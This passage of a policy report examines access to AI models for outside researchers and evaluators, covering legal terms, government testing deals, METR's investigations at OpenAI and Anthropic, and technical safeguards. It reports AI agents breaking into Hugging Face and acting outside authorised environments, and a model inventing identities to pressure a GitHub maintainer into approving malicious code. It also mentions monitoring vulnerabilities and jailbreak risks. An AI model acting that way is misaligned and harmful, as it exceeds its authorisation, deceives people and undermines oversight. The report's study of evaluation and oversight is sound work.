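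Davidson and colleagues studied the wording of these clauses and didn't interview researchers who had run into trouble, so their findings don't show whether developers would enforce the clauses against such work. They propose that developers add a standard research clause to their terms, permitting genuine studies that have ethical oversight.

A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, would go further. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI research in March 2024, covering both lawsuits and account closures. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit legal safe harbours for security research, according to Harrington and Vermeulen. It was unclear whether any of the six developers protected safety research in the same way. The difference matters because security researchers look for ways to break into a company's systems,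 while many safety researchers use an ordinary account to study the model's outputs.

For that second group, losing an account is probably a bigger risk than a lawsuit. Developers have rarely sued over their terms, and *Van Buren* limits the use of hacking law against people with authorised access. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute security researchers who act in good faith. A promise not to sue therefore protects safety researchers less than a promise to keep their accounts open, which developers have been slower to make.

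Developers have good reason to be careful with that second promise. If people could avoid a ban by saying they were researchers, attackers would say so, and companies that want to distil a model might too. Some developers may also be less keen to protect research that could embarrass them or support a copyright claim. The Midjourney case shows why researchers worry about this.

Developers have found a workable compromise for at least one event. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public test at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Participants used secure laptops and a special API with high usage limits, and were not banned for inappropriate prompts. An academic programme could similarly give approved safety researchers separate accounts that the developer monitors but does not automatically suspend. The developer would still need to check who the researchers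 were, and those planning the most critical studies might not want it to watch their work.

### A legal right to access

Academic AI programmes are voluntary, so a developer can reduce what it offers new applicants, as OpenAI did in November. Social media researchers in the European Union have a stronger position because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to certain data, and the European Commission can fine companies that refuse.

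In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act by obstructing researchers, using misleading verification badges and keeping a poor public record of advertisements. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting even its public data by automated means.

It is uncertain how far the same law applies to AI models. Harrington and Vermeulen thought it could cover those built into very large platforms. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had already used it to request data from Microsoft about public use of its Copilot chatbot. Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear how the law applies to language models. The EU's separate AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and test them, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that it doesn't set minimum conditions for access by outside researchers.

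Even a clear legal right can take years to enforce. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision, about twice as long as most of the academic awards last. Companies can also challenge such decisions in the EU's courts, which may delay access further.

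## How have access deals with outside safety evaluators and governments worked?

Outside evaluators see far more of AI companies' internal data than any academic programme offers, but the companies decide how much of it to make public. Governments have had less consistent access. Most developers were slow to keep their first promises of early testing, and in September 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's testing institute.

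### What the two sides have to settle

The parties have to agree on when the evaluator gets the model, how long it has, how much it may look at, what it must keep secret and who approves its report.

When outside evaluators test a model before its release, a worrying result can still delay the launch. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But METR has argued since January 2025 that pre-release testing is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Much of METR's recent work is about what happens inside the companies.

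Access can be limited to what a customer gets or extend to the company's own records. Deeper access exposes more of what the company wants to keep from competitors, so the company has more reason to control the evaluator's report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information but let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much the redactions matter, which they would not if the contract had kept the redactions secret.

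### Promises to governments

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. The companies had accepted no penalty for failing to provide it, so the institute had little power to make them do so.

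More formal agreements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, covering access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. Britain also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

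Anthropic was therefore free to refuse, and it did so with its latest model in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced AI.

Three months later, the British government was more positive. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, it said that its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". It also mentioned the institute's strong relationship with Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could test most leading models and miss one. The government didn't name the models or give the number of refusals, so Parliament couldn't tell from the answer how complete the testing was.

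Some MPs doubt that voluntary access is enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government whether it was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask AI companies whether they should be allowed to decide which models need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

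### The American framework of June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But a Commerce Department export-control directive made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

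Before June, a developer that refused a government test risked little more than bad publicity. Now it faced a US government that had already taken two models off the market for nearly three weeks. British officials have no comparable leverage over an American company. A developer with limited staff and a launch date to meet therefore has good reason to satisfy the US government first, but the published accounts don't establish that Anthropic turned the British institute down for this reason.

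The framework is also much more secret than METR's agreements. Ruberry noted concern in September about the administration's refusal to disclose it, and The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell what officials test for, which results would lead them to restrict a model, or whether they treat rival developers alike. A company that loses weeks of sales can't tell either if officials don't explain their decision.

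### How much METR has seen

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

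A report with few or no redactions can still leave out most of the evidence behind it. After the report with five missing passages, Anthropic's next one had no redactions for METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

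OpenAI's redactions have sometimes been minor. Sato, a METR employee, listed what OpenAI removed from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

In 2026 METR also began working inside the companies for longer periods. The table compares four projects, with working days based on a five-day week.

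| Project and publication date | People and time | Working days | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, March | 1 person, 3 weeks | 15 | Part of the monitoring and security systems |
| Misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, August | 3 people, 6 days | 18 | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, October | 2 people, 3 weeks | 30 | The monitoring system |
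| Anthropic's rate of progress, November | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | About 140 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |

Redwood Research, another AI safety group, supplied one person for each project at OpenAI. The August figure includes only days on OpenAI's premises, so it understates the total work. Both monitoring tests found new vulnerabilities with only a few weeks' access.

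### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

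OpenAI was generous within those limits. It had planned a two-day visit but invited METR back twice after METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and whether they were complete. It then supplied a broader set of transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, 400 times the maximum that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives an academic.

The team needed the credits because it had too much to read. The 1,300 transcripts, spread over 18 working days, came to about 72 per person per day, and METR described each transcript as extremely long. It delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Extra time would have helped more than extra data. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

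OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. Paraphrasing is workable for reporting what an agent did but less satisfactory for judging what it intended, because the exact wording may be the best evidence of intent.

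Still, METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions without the report noting it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

METR was less comfortable about the incentives. OpenAI commented on the draft's emphasis and tone as well as its facts, and METR made changes in response. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings. Even if those findings are sound, the report might have read differently if OpenAI had been obliged to let METR in.

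### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic went much further into a company's records. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In October, Anthropic described a broader commitment in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

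The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR examined benchmark scores, computing used in training, headcount and the staff's use of AI. It also saw scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor months before the public hears of it, or without ever being released.

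*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion, so the public learned only that Anthropic had stopped the check.

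#### What METR concluded

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, but METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

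METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the overall rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8. If it rose only to 1.3, AI would have added about 0.24. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

In informal polls, employees made larger claims, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may not lead to anything.

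#### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to leave out important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

These redactions matter more than OpenAI's did. The published benchmark analysis is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, and only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence needed to choose between them. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have offered different readings if it had been published.

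#### Did METR and Anthropic agree?

Anthropic broadly accepted METR's conclusions once they were public. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

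The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Without METR's access to the private report, nobody outside could have known otherwise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed so far.

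### Who else should see the evidence?

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity tests in which its models had acted outside their authorised environments, and requested logs. Anthropic replied without supplying them. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and asked the company to publish METR's findings on the incidents "in full".

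Casar objected particularly to the company's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. He wrote that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. He also pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. His points are a good argument for letting outsiders examine the logs, although an evaluator could do so without the company publishing them.

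In Britain, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the unredacted version of METR's November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) argued in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

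Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the information from the public, but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White had explained in the earlier letter why publication might help competitors, but not why a confidential reading by MPs would. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader adds a risk of a leak. It could also offer a supervised reading instead of a copy.

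#### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's argument that publication could accelerate AI research is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial confidentiality. If the redacted pages explain how AI is speeding up research, publishing them could help every other developer do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was asked to measure. Some safety information could also help attackers. Anthropic argues that deep access for evaluators lets the public hear reasoned conclusions without these risks.

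Redaction rights also make companies more willing to open their records. METR would probably have seen much less if it had insisted on publishing everything, and the public would not have learned about the private estimate.

#### The case against it

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Methods for measuring whether people could lose control of AI aren't yet settled, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement. She writes that other scientists may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

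She expects publication to let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share in private. It would also let scientists without a stake in faster development join the debate. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, so companies would gain less by choosing a lenient reviewer.

Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property, and her first argument works better for some evidence than for other evidence. Rivals would become safer if they copied a good way to monitor AI agents that OpenAI had published, but they would progress faster if Anthropic published exactly what had doubled its rate of progress and they copied that. Her argument about judging evaluators applies in both cases and is strongest where the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it at Anthropic.

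### Can METR afford to offend the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

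METR disclosed another conflict of interest in November. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, which was a sensible precaution. METR will probably face the problem again because it recruits from a small field.

Gyges wrote before METR published its November reports, in which it disputed Anthropic's public wording and disclosed how much the company had redacted. METR was evidently willing to embarrass Anthropic to some extent. It also has its own money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could hire more people.

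The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it can't do this kind of work unless companies let it in. When Anthropic dropped the check on its use of computing, METR could report the decision but not overrule it. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's chief executive compared evaluators to bank supervisors when he proposed embedding them in companies, but a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's permission to return.

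### Have evaluators kept the companies' secrets?

METR regarded two security incidents in 2026 as near-misses. In March, attackers stole an API key that gave access to public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, other attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the May attempt failed and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It spent more on security afterwards.

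People used Mythos Preview without authorisation, reportedly with help from someone at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, which is a closer example of people gaining access through an outside tester. It is hard to tell how typical these cases are because evaluators' contracts are mostly secret and a company that discovers a leaked finding may prefer to deal with it privately.

Evaluators who respect confidentiality can also cause problems for people outside the agreement. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Anthropic disclosure. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

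## Which technical controls reduce reliance on promises, and at what cost?

Controls that stop researchers from taking a copy away reduce reliance on promises the most. For data, that means a secure research environment with an output check. For AI models, it means running researchers' experiments on computers the developer controls. Both take staff and slow down research. Watermarks and marker strings are much cheaper, but they help only after a breach. Secured rooms should protect model weights well, though the case for using them in AI still rests on argument rather than tests.

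### Checking what leaves

When a researcher asks to take a file out of a secure research environment, the file waits in a holding area called an airlock until a person or program has checked it for information about individuals.

UK Biobank advises researchers publishing results to round their counts, leave out very small ones and merge categories that contain few people, which gives an idea of what a checker looks for. It also advises that each cell in summary statistics on a public website should cover at least 100 participants.

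Some of the best evidence for output checks comes from UK Biobank, whose platform lacked them. UK Biobank believes that all three datasets offered for sale in April 2026 left the platform as altered files that nobody inspected. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had already observed that the charity claimed to run a secure environment "seemingly without output checking". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called blocking downloads of participant data the most important of the later reforms, because the old arrangement was "built on trust".

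OpenSAFELY, a British service for analysing patients' health records, offers output checking to all its users, according to its *Onboarding new users*. It also publishes the code from all previous projects, so outsiders can see what researchers did with the data. A health-data service can therefore make output checking routine, but this example doesn't show how many disclosures the checks have prevented.

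#### Eighty people or a machine

UK Biobank thought manual checks would need about 80 full-time staff. Working 7.5 hours a day for 220 days a year, they would provide 132,000 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform. At an assumed cost of £50,000 per employee, the checks would cost £4 million a year, or £140 per researcher. The research charity Wellcome gave UK Biobank £20 million to establish the platform. Manual checks would have been expensive, but they seem affordable for a resource of this size.

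UK Biobank chose to build an automated system instead, and began work on its specification in March 2025. The system combines an airlock that holds outgoing files with an AI "decision engine" that judges them. UK Biobank expected to have the airlock by October or November 2026. The summary of its report schedules the automated system for early 2027, but an annex schedules the engine for April to June 2027. The annex is more detailed, so its dates are probably more reliable.

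An automated checker would still leave work for people. Suppose researchers submit 100,000 files a year and one in a thousand contains participant data. If the checker catches 95% of those 100 files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the result is:

| | Flagged | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Files with participant data | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless files | 4,995 | 94,905 |

In this invented example, staff would have to read 5,090 files instead of 100,000, but only about one in 54 would contain a problem. After weeks of false alarms, a tired reviewer might approve a bad file. Another five bad files would be released unreviewed. The example gives reason to doubt the Oversight Committee's statement that a repeat of the April breach "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place.

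In June, the committee said the platform would stay closed until UK Biobank had a manual or automated check, but Collins later planned to reopen it with a temporary ban on taking out results. Such a ban is very secure and needs no checkers, but it prevents researchers from publishing results that are still on the platform.

The repairs have other drawbacks. UK Biobank has paused additions to the dataset and expects the next release in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). The charity is also adding controls on what researchers upload, which should keep out untrusted software but may slow down teams that bring their own tools.

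#### What a checker misses

Output checks are much better at keeping personal data from getting out than at preventing unapproved uses of it. A checker looking for personal data would pass a table comparing the test scores of racial groups with several thousand people in each, because the table contains nothing about any individual. The group that misused American children's brain data could have got most of its findings past such a check. Only a reviewer who compared the table with the approved project would have a reason to object.

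Trained AI models are also difficult to check. A reviewer can open a spreadsheet and see that each row is a person, but a model's weights are millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. If the model has memorised some of its training records, as UK Biobank's committee feared, the reviewer can't tell by looking at the file. They would need to test the model, which takes longer and can't prove that no prompt would extract the records. The safest choice is to keep the model on the platform, but this makes it much less useful to other researchers.

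### One analysis from approval to publication

In a hypothetical project, a university proposes to study whether people who take a certain heart drug are less likely to develop dementia. The data holder approves the project and registers three researchers, each with their own login.

One of the three is busy and gives her password to a doctoral student who isn't registered. Containment has already failed, because an unauthorised person can read the records. The approval process can't detect this, and the server's log contains only the registered researcher's name. A second login step, such as a code sent to her phone, would stop a stranger who had stolen the password, but it would help less here because someone willing to share a password may share the code too.

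The student combines the drug and diagnosis records into a new file with one row per patient and saves it in the results folder, possibly by mistake. A platform that blocks only the original files will treat this one as a result. A checker who relies on that label will let it through, but one who opens the file will see 1,204 rows of individual patients and stop it. If the checker stops it, the shared password will have exposed the data to one unregistered person instead of to everyone he might send the file to.

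The student corrects the mistake and submits a summary table that divides the 1,204 patients into groups of 612, 418, 171 and 3. He knows the last count is too small to publish, so he leaves it blank but keeps the total. Any reader can recover the missing count by subtracting the other three from the total. To prevent this, UK Biobank asks researchers in its guidance to calculate totals without the suppressed counts. A checker who knows the rule sends the table back, and the team loses perhaps a few days. Without a check, the journal publishes the table and nobody can recall it.

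The student's access is still a breach, even though the published table is now safe. An output check would not reveal the breach, but the data holder might notice that the account was active while its owner was giving a lecture, or that the student's name appears on the paper but not on the project's list of researchers.

### Experiments on weights that stay put

Researchers who study how an AI model works need to read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and change some of them to see what happens.

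Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. At the first, an evaluator sees only a model's outputs and basic documentation. At the second, the evaluator gets partial access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word or the ability to train the model further. At the third, the evaluator gets full access, including the weights. Hurel and colleagues expect the third level to give the most accurate assessments, but it also makes theft easiest.

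Remote experiments give researchers much of the third level of access without giving them a copy of the model. The researcher writes a program that specifies which internal numbers to record or alter. A server runs it on the full model and sends back only the requested results.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers experiment remotely on large open models. They can trace how a model processes a sentence, change an activation and see how the answer changes, without buying the hardware needed to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The service is good evidence that remote experiments are useful. But anyone can download these models, so the service has not had to keep their weights secret.

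OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has worked on the case where both sides have a secret to protect. A government institute may not want a developer to see its test questions on biological weapons, and the developer won't give the institute its model. In a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, OpenMined used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The model and the questions go in, and only the agreed results come out. The pilot tested this method with public stand-ins, including GPT-2, rather than with a dangerous model.

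#### How much can a researcher take out?

Download limits protect model weights well because the files are so large. At 100 megabytes a day, downloading the 350 gigabytes of OPT-175B would take 3,500 days, or nearly ten years, and by then the model would be of little interest.

The same limit would restrict honest researchers. OPT-175B has 96 layers, and each produces 12,288 activations for every token of text. At two bytes per activation, that is about 2.4 megabytes per token, so the activations for a 1,000-token text would total about 2.4 gigabytes and take 24 days to download. Researchers would have to do their analysis on the server and download a summary, which is reasonable when they know what they are looking for but frustrating when they want to explore.

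Small outputs can still reveal something about a model. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who recovered part of a commercial language model through its normal interface. A developer therefore needs to consider what the results contain as well as their size. Enclaves can also leak information through side effects such as how long a calculation takes.

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous kind of access to give researchers. Much of that danger disappears if researchers work on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, but the developer must then pay to run another copy of a very large model, perhaps for a single team.

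### Marks that show where a copy came from

A developer can alter the weights differently in each recipient's copy of a model, by too little to affect its performance, and record who received which pattern of changes. If a copy appears online, the developer checks the record to see whose pattern it matches.

A few marks are enough to tell recipients apart. Ten two-valued marks give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, enough for each of the 668 recipients of OPT-175B to have a different one. With 40 marks, a random pattern has less than a one-in-a-billion chance (668/2⁴⁰) of matching any recipient's. The extra marks also help if someone has compressed or retrained the model, which may damage some of the marks.

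UK Biobank has a similar system for data. Every participant has a different code in each project, according to a tender document on Contracts Finder, the British government's procurement site. That explains how analysts could trace screenshots from a Chinese marketplace to particular hospitals. A drawback for researchers is that two projects can't directly match their records of the same person.

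The tracing worked well, but it identified only the project, so it couldn't show who had used a registered researcher's login. A mark identifies whose copy leaked, but not whether the recipient was careless, dishonest or the victim of a theft. Mistral's watermark on Miqu didn't stop people from running the model, because a marked file works the same as an unmarked one. Recipients may be more careful if they know their copies are marked and expect a penalty, but most penalties so far have been mild.

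Hurel and colleagues also suggest watermarking a model's outputs as a defence against theft. A watermarked model uses certain words more often, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. If a rival developer trains its own model on enough of these outputs, that model may pick up traces of the pattern. This could strengthen a complaint about distillation, though the rival would already have the outputs.

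#### Marker strings in test questions

Marker strings, often called canary strings, help reveal whether a developer has trained a model on a test. The test's makers put a long random string into every file. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If they leave these files in, the model may learn the string along with the questions.

A fair check compares the string with others like it. The test's makers could generate 1,000 random strings, put one in the test and keep the other 999 private, then measure the probability the model assigns to each. If the model has never seen any of them, the one in the test has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability. This check requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

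A positive result when checking a model for the marker string shows that the model has seen the string, but it might have come from a web page discussing the test. A negative result proves even less, because somebody may have copied the questions without the marker, or the model may have learned the questions but not a meaningless string. Markers also can't detect a developer that repeatedly tests experimental versions and keeps the best, which was one of the concerns about FrontierMath. But they cost almost nothing and don't hinder researchers, so test makers have little reason to leave them out.

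### Secured rooms and locked-down terminals

Some evaluators need to see material that a developer won't share over an ordinary connection. AI safety researchers Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model, and propose giving evaluators full access to the model in secure reading rooms like those used by intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry. Visitors hand over their phones before entering, staff inspect the room for hidden devices, and the walls block sound and radio signals.

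Their milder option is a locked-down laptop that does little except identify the user and connect to the developer's research system. It can't use USB ports, printers or external displays. Evaluators can still read the screen and type, but they can't easily move large files.

This works for the same reason as a download limit. A person typing five characters a second without a break, at one byte per character, would need about 89 years to copy the 14 gigabytes of the smallest LLaMA. Ideas are much harder to contain, because an evaluator could memorise a paragraph describing a new training method in a few minutes. A locked room can't stop someone from remembering the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report, so the developer still depends on the evaluator's promise to protect ideas.

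#### Seven risks and their safeguards

Hurel and colleagues give the fullest account of what could go wrong when outsiders test a private model. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The table pairs their seven risks with some of the technical safeguards they suggest.

| Risk | What it means | Suggested safeguard |
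|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody copies the weights or distils the model | Enclaves and systems that block exports |
| Capability reconstruction | Somebody learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access limited to the evaluation task |
| Model manipulation | Somebody alters the model or its safety controls | None listed under this heading |
| Jailbreak | Somebody gets past the model's refusals | Further training only in an isolated system |
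| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Tools that detect data leaving |
| Credential compromise | Somebody else obtains an evaluator's login | Multi-factor authentication and hardware keys |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work has ended | Credentials that expire automatically |

The table lists no control for manipulation, which is odd because manipulation is the main danger of the type of access that Hurel and colleagues consider riskiest. Isolated training, which they list under jailbreaks, would address part of that danger.

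They describe their risk ratings as indicative, and most of their examples come from outside evaluations. They class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, although somebody deliberately posted the weights. The classification affects the choice of safeguard, because better training might prevent an accident, but only a block on exports would also have stopped a recipient who meant to leak the model.

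The last two safeguards are the least burdensome and the best supported by real cases, including the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the theft of an API key from METR. A key that expired daily would have cut off a thief within 24 hours, unless the thief could also renew it. Evaluators would have to log in more often, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with working in a guarded room.

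#### What evaluators would lose

Volkov and colleagues leave the downsides of secure rooms for later work, and ask whether a room would reduce an evaluator's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. The answer matters because evaluators already have little time. If a secure room had halved the speed of METR's team at OpenAI, the team would have done nine days' work in its 18 working days. The room would also have needed its own powerful models and computers to run the AI agents that helped METR read transcripts.

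Volkov and colleagues point out that rooms could give some university researchers computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. But they propose putting the rooms in universities and AI hubs, which would be of little use to a team in Kampala unless somebody built one nearby. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. METR can hire people to prepare for the assessment, but a group of three academics may have to give up the project.

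Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which would help to catch a thief. But if the developer reads those logs, it can see what an evaluator suspects before the evaluator has finished, and prepare its response or decline the next request for data. A neutral organisation could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, but the developer would then have to trust that organisation to notice breaches.
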